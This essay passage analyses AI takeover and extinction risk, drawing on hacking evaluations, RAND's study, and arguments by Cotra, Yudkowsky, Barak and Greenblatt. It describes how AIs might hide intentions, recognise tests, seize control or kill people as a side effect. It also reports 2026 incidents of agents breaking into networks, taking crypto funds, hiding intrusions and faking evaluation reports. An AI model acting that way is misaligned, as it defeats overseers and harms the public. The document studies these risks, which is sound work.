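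Real work is messier than a benchmark, so some gap is unsurprising, but a gap this large suggests that the benchmarks overstate AI's abilities. The company data may also understate them. Naam discusses the objections that some of the tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic's models may be far ahead of the others.

Reliability matters a great deal in a takeover, because a failed step might alert the defenders. Suppose a secret plan has 20 steps and any failure exposes it. An AI that succeeds 80% of the time at each step has about a 1% chance of completing the plan. At 99% per step, its chance rises to 82%. A time horizon measured at a 50% success rate is little evidence of that kind of reliability. An AI that can fail without anyone noticing has a much better chance, because it can try again.

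Models also lag on work that a computer can't check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to invent new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Recruiting accomplices and choosing the right moment to act are closer to this kind of work than to programming.

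Hacking now looks like the least fanciful part of the takeover stories. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a test on the institute's hardest simulated company network, which had strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models took control of the network in every completed run without human help, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. No model had beaten even the institute's simulation of a small, poorly defended network until April.

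Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The testers had switched off its safeguards, no security team was watching, and an error in the setup gave it a head start. The test shows that a model can get through a hardened network on its own, but not whether it could do so against defenders trying to stop it, some of them with equally capable AI.

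The speed of AI research also matters, because both takeover stories rely on AI that improves its successors. METR examined this from inside Anthropic and found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, as summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR also found that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the difference. Mowshowitz considers this several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline.

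Outsiders can't check the estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative, and that much of it could support more than one interpretation. A doubling is also far less than the speedup in the story, where AI has made OpenBrain's research on methods about 50 times faster when Agent-4 begins to plot against its makers.

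### From computers to power stations

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned about AI agents taking over the internet. The new hacking results make that easier to imagine. But an AI that controlled every computer on the internet would still depend on people to run the power stations, mend the cables and make the chips. If they stopped, its computers would stop too, some at once and the rest as parts wore out. An AI could get around this by keeping people at work or replacing them.

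An AI could keep people at work more easily if they didn't know anything had changed. Most employees never meet whoever decides what their company does. A power station would run as usual if an AI had taken over the systems that set its schedule and paid its staff. In *AI 2027*, human labourers build the robot factories for very high wages, while Agent-5 instructs them through phones and smart glasses.

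Concealment can't last indefinitely, however. Once people knew, they could strike, cut cables or disconnect data centres, but it's less certain that they would. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an off switch may not be enough because the AI may be running in many places, and people may fail to notice the danger or may depend too heavily on the system to do without it. Shutting down every large data centre would also stop payments and deliveries and cut off access to hospital records, so a government that wasn't sure it faced a takeover would hesitate to do it.

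But people who put up with an AI's control because resisting would do too much harm could change their minds if its rule became more harmful than resistance. They could also use the delay to restore manual controls and build computers that the AI couldn't reach. An AI that relied on human workers would hold power much as an unpopular government does, and those workers could someday overthrow it. To make its control permanent, it would need either people who never wanted to resist or machines that could replace its workers.

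In *AI 2027*, factories are making a million robots a month at the end of 2028. If output then doubled every year, the rate Kokotajlo and colleagues expect of a robot economy that has to supply itself, the factories would make roughly 30 million more robots by mid-2030, or about one for every 250 people. Trade with the human economy makes growth faster in their scenario, and if output doubled every six months, the factories would make about 60 million over the same period.

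Even 60 million robots couldn't guard eight billion people. They might be enough to run the AI's own power stations and chip factories, which employ a small share of the world's workers. But those plants rely on mines, railways and repair shops, which employ many more. The AI in the story succeeds mainly because governments and the media already support it.

A doubling time of one year is a bold assumption. Kokotajlo and colleagues defend it by noting that a modern car factory produces about its own weight in cars in less than a year, and that countries quickly converted their factories to war production in the 1940s. But a car factory doesn't make its own machine tools or the chips inside them, and wartime factories had a trained workforce. A superintelligence could design better tools, but it would still have to wait for concrete to set and spend time testing and fixing new machines.

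If growth took ten years instead of two, the AI would have to keep its secret, or its popularity, for much longer. A takeover would still be possible, but people would have more time to notice what was happening and to train systems they could trust.

### How little power is enough?

A takeover story requires an omnipotent AI if the AI defeats a united and alert humanity almost at once, or if its microscopic machines work as soon as it has designed them. Both would take experiments and factories, which thought alone can't supply. Without omnipotence, Sable's story loses its last step, but the rest survives if Sable is superintelligent and people come to rely on it before they find out what it is. The rest might survive even if Sable were many copies of an expert-level AI, though it would then have less room for mistakes.

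The race ending of *AI 2027* needs superintelligence, but not unlimited power. The AI still has to wait years for its robots. During those years it must outwit its makers, two governments and many weaker AI monitors while building an industry faster than anyone ever has. Ordinary political skill might be enough to win over the committee, but it wouldn't be enough to build the factories.

In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs no smarter than skilled humans could take control if there were enough copies of them with enough access. They would have to coordinate in secret, and people would already have to have given them work throughout the economy, including some control of robots and weapons. Present hardware could run enough copies. Current AIs still lack the necessary judgement and reliability, though both are improving, and the necessary robots are also missing.

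Sienicki and Sienicki describe the danger as a gap between what AI can do and what people can control:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t).

Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the formula is only a way of thinking about the problem. It does show that the gap can grow even if AI stops improving. If a government lets AI run its power grid and dismisses the engineers who know how to run it by hand, C_control falls without the AI becoming any cleverer. An AI that people had spent ten years putting in charge might need no more ability than the staff it replaced to take control for good, while one that people resisted from the first day would need something close to omnipotence.

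## Does killing everyone take more than taking control?

An AI with permanent control of the world's power stations and factories would not have to kill anyone to keep that control. That it would kill everyone is a further claim, and a demanding one. If a disease killed 99.99% of the world's 8 billion people, about 800,000 would survive, and a few thousand might be enough for the population to recover eventually. To leave fewer than 4,000 survivors, the disease would have to miss fewer than one person in two million.

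If four thousand people survived in scattered groups of ten, the groups might never find one another, and the species could still die out slowly. But scattered people are also hard to reach in the first place, and islanders who hear of a plague can close their harbour.

### What RAND found

RAND, an American research organisation, studied this question in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025). Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began as sceptics. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they counted nothing short of complete extinction.

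The RAND team began with nuclear war. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the team's report at length, lists three ways AI might cause a nuclear war. A government could put AI into its chain of command, an AI could deceive leaders with propaganda or false data, or an AI could break into the launch systems. The team found no plausible way for any of these to end in extinction. The nine nuclear powers have a little over 12,000 warheads, too few to hit everyone or to irradiate all the world's farmland. Even if an AI aimed the warheads at the places with the most to burn, they would throw up less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

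Engineered disease came closer to being a way to kill everyone. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it infected, and that an AI could spread it around the world quickly. But the AI would also have to go after communities that had cut themselves off. By then, the deaths of engineers and power workers would almost certainly have shut down the infrastructure it ran on. The team couldn't tell whether this was a likely extinction risk, but didn't rule it out.

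The third method was deliberate climate disruption. People could survive ordinary global warming by moving towards the poles, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, would leave nowhere on Earth fit to live. The report calls this "a true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of the team's hypothesis, but describes AI's part in it as unclear. A determined government might make the gases without AI, so we learn least about AI from RAND's most convincing route to extinction.

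An attacker could also combine methods. If nuclear weapons destroyed the places where survivors gathered, the disease would not need to be as lethal, and a small remaining population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Nuclear weapons could therefore contribute to extinction, even though the team found no plausible way for them to cause it alone.

In RAND's view, an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

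- an objective of causing it;
- control of key physical systems, such as chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection;
- the ability to keep running without human maintenance.

The team concluded that an AI without all four would fail, though it thought somebody might create one that had them, perhaps unintentionally.

### Does extinction have to be the objective?

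RAND's first condition requires a stronger form of harmful intent than a takeover does, because an AI can deceive its overseers without wanting anybody dead. That intent doesn't have to come from ill will, since an AI might have a practical reason for wanting people gone. But Vermeer is firm that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident.

This result depends partly on which scenarios the team chose. Missiles and engineered plagues are weapons, so somebody has to aim them. For the climate scenario, the report instead cites the need to hide the production of so much gas from human observers. That makes sense while the observers could still stop the AI, but an AI that had already taken control would have no need to hide.

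The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns on these dangers, raised a related objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (June 2025). Conquerors rarely kill everyone they conquer. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the population. An AI could likewise take control with few deaths and then cause extinction by any method, over any length of time.

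The Dutch example is weaker than it looks, because the occupation lasted only five years and outside armies helped to end it. But the point about time is a good one, because a remote community that might wait out a plague would find it much harder to hide from an opponent with centuries to look. The Observatory still doesn't remove RAND's first condition. It says that an AI in control could cause extinction "if desired", and an AI that didn't desire it would need some other reason to let everyone die.

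### Extinction as a side effect

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares gives reasons why an AI that is completely indifferent to people would kill them. He quotes Yudkowsky's line that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". The living world contains a lot of energy, and the sun contains vastly more. If the AI enclosed the sun to collect its output, the Earth would freeze. Soares answers the objection that humans haven't killed all the cows by pointing out that the number of horses fell dramatically once people had cars. He adds that people who had built one superintelligence might build another, so the AI would be safer without them.

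Only the freezing Earth is strictly a side effect. An AI that burned people as fuel, or killed them to prevent a rival, would intend to harm them.

Paul Christiano, replying to Soares in the comments, thinks a ruined climate is a much more plausible cause of death than an enclosed sun. Very fast industrial growth could make the Earth uninhabitable through its by-products. Something similar may have happened in the Late Devonian, when the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and is thought to have helped cause the loss of three-quarters of all species. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers writing in *Noema* in 2023, use this example to show that cleverer species don't naturally wipe out less clever ones, but it also shows that an extinction can happen without anyone intending it.

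Taking people's land would probably not kill everyone. Even in Critch and Tsimerman's farmland scenario, only "most remaining humans" die within a few years after commercial farming ends. To kill the rest, the machine economy would have to change the air, oceans or temperature of the whole planet.

### How much industry would that take?

The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. Solar farms on all the world's cropland might produce roughly ten times that, so machines could be competing with people for farmland once they used around 200 terawatts, although they could build in deserts first.

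Heating the whole planet takes far more. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, and its absolute temperature rises roughly with the fourth root of the heat it has to get rid of. If industry released another 30,000 terawatts, from nuclear fusion for instance, the temperature would go up by a factor of

(150,000 / 120,000)^(1/4) ≈ 1.06,

or about 15 °C. That would take 1,500 times as much energy as the world uses now, and people might still be able to live near the poles.

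If the machine economy doubled every year, the rate *AI 2027* forecasts for its robots, it would reach ten times today's energy use in a little over three years and 1,500 times in under eleven. At a more familiar 2.5% a year, it would take over 90 years to reach ten times and about 300 to reach 1,500 times. Toxic pollution or potent greenhouse gases could do the damage sooner, but with ordinary growth people would have generations to object.

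The machines would also have to manage without people. Richards and colleagues point out that this would mean automating the whole supply chain behind AI, from mining and shipping to making chips and laying cables. They expected this to take a long time, partly because robotics was progressing much more slowly than software, and they saw each major step as a chance for people to intervene.

Checkpoints help only if people want to stop. In the farmland scenario, people willingly pass every checkpoint because each step is profitable. The side-effect route therefore assumes that people have already lost control, or given it away, and that they stay powerless while the industry grows.

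Andrew Critch and David Krueger, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), think it conceivable that AI could cause human extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence. Machines of limited ability could poison the air if there were enough of them and nobody could switch them off, though they would probably need much longer to build an economy that ran itself.

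### Why an AI might leave people alive

An AI that still needed human workers would have a reason to keep them alive. Richards and colleagues liken AI's need for people to humans' need for oxygen-producing plants, and think cooperation is far more likely than competition. This need would protect people only until machines could do the work. Soares expects an AI to stop trading with humans once it can turn their atoms into something more useful.

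Caution could lead an AI either to spare people or to kill them. Killing people might turn human allies against an AI that still needed them, or provoke a war it could lose. If it spared them, they might build a rival. Another commenter on Soares's post replies that guarding against this would take few resources, since an AI civilisation could assign several superintelligent police to every human being.

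The remaining possibility is that an AI cares slightly about people. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. For an AI planning for the next ten billion years, a year is one part in ten billion of that time. If it gave human survival even slightly more weight than that, it would accept the delay. It might still boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, leaving them alive but disempowered in especially bleak conditions.

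Christiano thinks an AI would quite likely care about humans at least slightly, because minds usually have messy preferences. One trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting wildlife or honouring other cultures' gods. Soares replies that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that survives as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as fully aligning it. An AI that valued something resembling humans might also replace them with an improved imitation.

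Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI would care at least a little about people at about 85%, and thinks this would be enough to protect them from the industrial expansion about 80% of the time. Multiplying the two gives a 68% chance of protection. A commenter on his post puts the chance that an AI would care at all at no more than 10–15%. With the middle of that range, 12.5%, and Greenblatt's 80%, the chance of protection falls to 10%. No experiment has shown which estimate is closer, because nobody has observed what an AI with that much power would do.

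An AI that cared slightly about people might still not spare them if it were impatient. If it cared only about the next ten years, a one-year delay to spare them would take up a tenth of that time. Christiano worries more about competition, and considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. A few days' head start barely changes how much AIs can eventually acquire in total, but it could decide which of them wins a war. So a takeover by many AIs may be more dangerous to human survival than a takeover by one.

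Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, there would be about a 25% chance of extinction within 300 years, and that on average about half of the people now living would die. He attributes roughly 15 of the 25 percentage points to the side effects of industrial expansion, which RAND left out, 5 to the violence of the takeover and 4 to AIs that actively want to kill people. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He also counts some changes to a person's mind without consent as death, so his 25% covers more than biological extinction.

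Greenblatt and Christiano both expect a weaker AI to kill more people during a takeover, because it would find it harder to make itself safe in any other way. So an AI close to omnipotence would have the least to gain from killing everyone, even though it could do so easily.

### Where each route can be stopped

Sienicki and Sienicki name six barriers that can prevent a dangerous AI from causing a permanent catastrophe. The table applies them to three routes to extinction and gives an example of what could stop each route.

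| Barrier | An AI tries to kill everyone | People use AI to try it | Machine industry ruins the planet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The AI has no goal that extinction would serve | Little help if the AI simply follows instructions | The AI values people enough to leave them what they need |
| Evaluation | Testers discover its aims | Testers find that it can help make weapons | Officials notice how little industry still depends on people |
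| Containment | It can't reach laboratories, robots or chemical plants | Safeguards block dangerous requests | Machines can't take land or build plants without permission |
| Governance | Regulators forbid its release | Governments restrict materials and equipment | Laws protect farmland and air |
| Intervention | People shut it down in time | Police stop the attackers, or doctors contain the disease | Governments halt construction while they still can |
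| Preservation or recovery | Isolated groups survive and the AI breaks down | Isolated groups survive and nobody hunts them | Some people live on in sealed shelters |

The last barrier matters more for extinction than for any other outcome because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, rebuilding institutions can't bring back a species. This barrier is strongest against human attackers. A cult that released a plague would be exposed to it too, and would have no robots to search remote islands for survivors. Mass-casualty misuse is therefore a much more plausible way to kill billions than to kill everyone.

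An AI that attacked before it could maintain itself would face the same problem. If it waited until robots could run its power stations, it could go on searching for survivors, but it would first have to get past every earlier barrier without revealing what it was doing. RAND's Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics, measures that would help against both human and AI attackers.

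The last barrier is the weakest one against the side effects of industry. Even remote places share the planet's atmosphere, and a sealed shelter needs power and spare parts that the machines might not supply. People would have to stop the industrial expansion early, while factories still needed their labour and governments could still refuse permission to build. After that, their survival would depend on whether the AI cared about keeping them alive.

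### What the harsher ending adds

Extinction requires more malice while people can still resist. In that case, RAND's conclusion holds up well, because somebody has to intend their deaths and work persistently to cause them. Once people have lost control, disregard is enough, provided that the machines' industry keeps growing and nothing makes them leave room for humans. A deliberate takeover would still have involved harmful intent earlier, but if people had gradually handed over control themselves, extinction could happen without harmful intent at any stage.

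Killing everyone takes more power than taking control, though less than omnipotence. An AI can rule through human workers, but it can't kill them all until machines can replace every one of them. It must then either find the last survivors or alter the whole planet, and both take years of industrial work. Extinction scenarios still don't rest on a single accident, because one mistake could start a disaster but would be very unlikely to kill everyone who lived through it.

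## Does everything depend on one accident?

The familiar story's third assumption, a single accident, combines the claim that the catastrophe depends on one event with the claim that this event is a fluke. A fluke is a failure that probably wouldn't happen again if people could repeat the attempt.

Suppose a new bridge collapses under the first lorry to cross it. If a worker forgot to tighten some bolts, a second bridge built from the same plans would probably stand. If the engineer made the beams half as strong as needed, the second bridge would fall too. Each collapse is a single event, but only the one with the loose bolts is a fluke. The best-known argument that humanity gets only one chance with AI is about flaws like the weak beams, which would cause another failure if we could try again the same way.

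### The first critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote the story of Sable, argue in *A Closer Look at Before and After* that developers have to find their safety methods before any AI can take over the world, and that those methods have to keep working once one can. Their reason is that developers can watch their systems fail and correct them before that point, but a failure after it may leave nobody able to correct anything. The piece is an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

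An AI also has more to gain by misbehaving in the second period. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to making a colleague the dictator of a country. You could first test him as mock dictator of a town, but he would know that the townspeople were watching and could still refuse him the job. You would learn little from his good behaviour there about what he would do once he had an army.

Developers might try to fool an AI into believing that it could already take over. But an AI that falls for the trick is less capable than one that would see through it, so the test wouldn't show how the more capable AI would behave. Developers might instead study an AI's inner workings and predict what it would do with real power. That prediction would rest on a theory of how AI minds change as they become more capable, and nobody could test the theory in the conditions that matter. It could work well for weaker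 AIs and still fail for more capable ones, just as Newton's laws made excellent predictions for two centuries but fail near the speed of light.

This argument depends on one decisive event, the first time a misaligned AI is able to take over, but not on bad luck. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try when they have robust tools and strong theories. They think AI researchers have neither, so they expect failure whichever company makes the attempt. In their argument, the first critical try is almost certain to fail, whereas in an accident story failure is unlikely and happens through bad luck.

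Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, from 2022, has the same structure. Alex, the model that behaves well only while people are in control, eventually launches a coup. Cotra considers a takeover more likely than not under the story's assumptions, such as companies racing ahead with few precautions. Nothing in the process has to break down. Cotra calls the attempt "a consequence of Alex generalizing well", meaning that Alex seizes power by applying what it learned in training to a new situation.

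Human control weakens after the company releases hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to do research. The copies work so fast that the company's staff are like people from 1700 watching a sped-up film of history up to 2022. Staff can still reward crude results such as higher profits, but they can't judge individual decisions. The copies are now acting in situations that differ from those they trained in, which researchers call *distribution shift*. Cotra doesn't think events would follow this exact story, and expects slower progress and more specialised models. The simple version is meant to show where the training method leads if nobody takes special precautions.

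Both arguments depend on a claim about training rather than on a fluke. Anyone who thinks that current methods usually produce the intended goals will set f much lower and will see a takeover as a matter of bad luck.

### Would smaller failures come first?

According to Lawfare's review of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares leave open what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, thinks there will be a long series of smaller failures. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), he argues that AI improves continuously, that its various skills pass human level at different times, and that people get better AI to defend themselves with along the way.

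In Barak's extension of the story of Bob, companies would employ many generations of Bobs as interns, then as managers, and perhaps as the real mayor of a town, long before anyone made one a dictator. Every Bob would have to hide his intentions perfectly while making mistakes at other work. Barak finds this very unlikely. He expects failures of growing size along the way, so if humanity still ended in disaster, it would have "had many shots and missed them all".

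Yudkowsky replied in the comments that even if progress is gradual, lessons from failures that people survive still have to apply to the first failure that "kills the observer". He is right, but lessons often do hold in new conditions. Another participant pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The disagreement is over whether having the power to take over changes an AI's behaviour in a way that earlier tests would miss.

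One commenter described conditions in which they would miss it. Suppose AIs above some level of ability X can reliably hide bad intentions, and a takeover requires a much higher level, Y. Suppose also that each AI would be content to let a later one take over. Researchers could then catch deceptive AIs only below X, but their safety methods would have to work up to Y. The AIs they caught would be bad at hiding their intentions and might be a poor guide to the others. Barak's case is much stronger if X is close to Y. It is also stronger if AIs don't care what their successors achieve, because an AI that expects its developers to replace it then has a reason to act early, even with a poor chance of success.

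Pinker also writes in the Popular Science piece that engineers develop AI in small steps, test it before they use it and keep adjusting it for safety, as they do with any other technology. This is a good answer to a story in which people hand the world over to an untested machine, but in Cotra's story the company tests Alex and Alex passes.

Barak's reply makes the one-try argument less convincing, but it doesn't make catastrophe depend on a single accident. If people get many chances, a catastrophe requires them to waste a lot of them. Barak admits they might do this by explaining each failure away.

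### The warnings of 2026

AI companies had many small failures to learn from in 2026, the best known being the attack on Hugging Face. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its models. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), most happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later. One agent got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data, although it had questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. Another found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and made a payment from it to finish a task. On 6 October, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

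OpenAI admitted in an August report that agents had also broken into its own systems during tests and sometimes tried to hide it (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked*, 2026).

In June, an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that no personal information was believed to be among them at that stage (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*). Officials were infuriated that OpenAI took months to disclose the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Albanese described the hack in a speech at the UN and complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's head. The incident may also have affected three other government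 systems (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

Outsiders discovered some of the misbehaviour. Researchers documented more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents had made to a German-language coding wiki since mid-May. OpenAI already knew about the edits but had chosen not to tell the public because the incident resembled others it had shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers then found traces of the agents elsewhere. To help one another with their tasks, the agents had left links on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher.

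AI agents have failed in similar ways so often that the failures are unlikely to be flukes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and British government researchers disclosed cases in which models left their test environments and broke into other organisations' networks. IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the two companies gave much the same explanation, that minor operational mistakes had let the agents get online and that tasks that were too difficult or impossible had driven them to cheat. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists another 21 cases from Anthropic's reports on its models, 13 of them involving Claude Mythos Preview.

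Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner whom Forlini quotes, suspects that models learn to cheat during training. When an automated grader misses cheating, it rewards the cheat, and the model becomes more likely to cheat again. Any company that trains models this way could get the same result. But the published cases can't show how often this happens, because companies choose which cases to publish, and calculating a rate also requires the number of tasks that went well.

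OpenAI says it has responded by strengthening its security, cutting models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, improving its grading and extending its monitoring to cover both. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September the company also began rolling out a new internal process for reporting safety problems. Barak and Pinker would hope for corrections like these. Disclosure also became faster, with the 6 October incident made public within ten days.

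Governments first responded mostly with criticism and calls for regulation. In the United States, these came from lawmakers of both parties and from state law enforcement officials. Emails and texts in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) suggest that Australia's government had itself been slow.

Delay makes a warning less useful. A model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family made the cryptocurrency payment on 26 June, and OpenAI found out in September, when it was already rolling out a more capable successor, GPT-6 Astra. At the doubling time Kinniment and colleagues measured, the length of tasks AI can complete grows by more than half over a delay that long.

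### Do lessons from weak systems carry over?

Some lessons are about a model's surroundings. Cutting off internet access protects against any AI that can't find another way out, but stronger systems are better at finding one. Other lessons are about the model itself, and Cotra thinks the easiest way to apply them could backfire.

If the company catches Alex breaking its security rules, the simplest response is to penalise the behaviour in training and search for similar behaviour to penalise too. Cotra expects this to greatly reduce the misbehaviour that researchers can detect. But it would also teach Alex to avoid anything that people could punish later, which would still leave it the option of a coup too quick for anyone to punish. Cotra writes that penalties "would likely select for patience". The company would see fewer incidents whether Alex had become safer or only more careful.

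The agents of 2026 broke rules to pass a single test and left traces all over the public internet. This is some evidence that current models are not holding back misbehavior until a better opportunity, though a model that did so would be the hardest kind to notice.

Models that recognise tests make the evidence weaker still. Suppose researchers think a model is as likely to be safe as unsafe. A safe model always passes their test, and an unsafe one that doesn't recognise the test passes one time in ten. If the model passes, the chance that it is safe rises to

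0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 91%.

Now suppose that an unsafe model recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well when it does. It will pass 91% of the time. By the same calculation, a model that passes has only a 52% chance of being safe, so the researchers have learned almost nothing. These figures are invented, but they show that the value of a good result depends heavily on how often models can tell they are being tested.

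Bad results become harder to interpret too, as they did when Mythos 5 treated its real targets as part of a simulation.

Researchers can search a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but this may be getting harder. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI found in its evaluations that Astra's reasoning can reveal substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's. The record of 2026 therefore supports Barak's prediction that people would see failures early, but it is much weaker evidence that they have fixed the causes.

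### Many chances to fail

A risk that looks like a fluke to each person who takes it can become substantial if enough people take it often enough. Suppose five AI developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. Over ten years that makes 50 chances, and if they are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

Investigators might well trace the catastrophe to one mistake at one company, but that mistake would explain very little. If that company had never existed, the other four would still have had a 33% chance of causing a catastrophe.

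The 39% depends on the developers' chances of failure being independent. If all five used the same method, so that in any year either all of them failed or none did, the ten-year figure would fall to just under 10%. It would fall by about as much if every developer learned enough to halve its risk each year. If the risk grew as the systems became more capable, the figure would be higher than 39%.

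### Safeguards that fail together

Developers who share a flaw give the world fewer separate chances of disaster, but safeguards that share a flaw make each chance more dangerous. Safety engineers often compare safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, apply this model to AI with four layers of protection:

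- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
- *Alignment*: powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
- *Oversight*: powerful AI has dangerous goals, but people reliably detect and disable it.

AI destroys humanity only if all four layers fail. Cappelen and his co-authors define destruction as extinction, near-extinction or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, over a few thousand years. They estimate its probability by multiplying together each layer's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. The table shows their figures for five imaginary people.

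| Chance that the layer works, if the earlier ones fail | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **AI destroys humanity** | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.88% | 65.61% |

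The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on each layer's chance of failing, which makes their estimates of the risk of destruction differ by a factor of 6,561. Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist's figures are unreasonable given the challenges each layer faces. Even someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance of protecting humanity must give alignment and oversight a combined chance of at least 75% to keep the risk of destruction at or below 5%.

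The moderate optimist's result also shows why common causes matter. Four safeguards that each fail half the time will all fail together about 6% of the time if they are independent. If they share a flaw, so that they all fail whenever one does, the figure is 50%. A small chance of a shared flaw is enough to make a difference. Suppose that 10% of the time a common flaw disables all four, and that each safeguard still fails half the time overall. They will then all fail together

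0.1 + 0.9 × (4/9)⁴ ≈ 13.5%

of the time, more than twice as often as independent safeguards.

Cappelen and colleagues' method can allow for this, because each figure in the table is conditional on the earlier layers having failed. Judging each layer on its own and then multiplying the results would be a mistake.

Alignment and oversight are likely to share flaws. An AI that deceives its developers about its goals makes both fail, and a public that can't see the problem has little reason to support a ban. OpenAI's incidents include small examples of shared flaws. In the hospital-data case, an automated grader didn't consistently flag the agent's behaviour and marked some of its responses correct. The model that tried to upload fraudulent reports was also a grader. Companies that use AI to check AI of the same kind may be adding a safeguard that fails in the same situations as the first.

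Failures can also strengthen a later layer. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is one of the more plausible routes to a ban, just as the Hindenburg disaster ended the use of airships. To have that effect, an accident has to be fairly large, clearly caused by AI, and impossible to keep from happening again with a small adjustment. Even then a ban may not follow, since cars kill over a million people a year and remain legal. By these standards, the incidents of 2026 were unlikely to lead to a ban, because they did little damage and companies traced much of the trouble to mistakes they could correct.

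Safety work that prevents an accident can also prevent the restrictions the accident would have prompted. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody restricts the research, and by 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They want safety researchers to put more effort into using accidents and near misses to secure restrictions on dangerous research, but they don't conclude that people should let disasters happen.

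### One event or many?

A scenario depends on a single accident only if developers' methods are generally sound and one freak failure still causes a catastrophe. None of the nine scenarios has to happen this way. Takeover by one superintelligence would depend on a single accident only if training usually worked and the first system able to take over happened to be an exception.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, that takeover requires one decisive event, but no bad luck. If smaller failures come first, it also requires that people don't learn enough from them. An AI-assisted coup and mass-casualty misuse also depend on decisive events, but somebody plans them, and more attempts may follow a failed one. Takeover by many AIs could happen in a single coup, as in Cotra's story, or through a long series of smaller losses of control.

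War between states needs a trigger, but when relations are tense enough, many different events could start it. Runaway competition requires many firms to make the same choice, while accumulated crises and cascading failures require repeated faults or a shared weakness. Gradual disempowerment may not require any failure.

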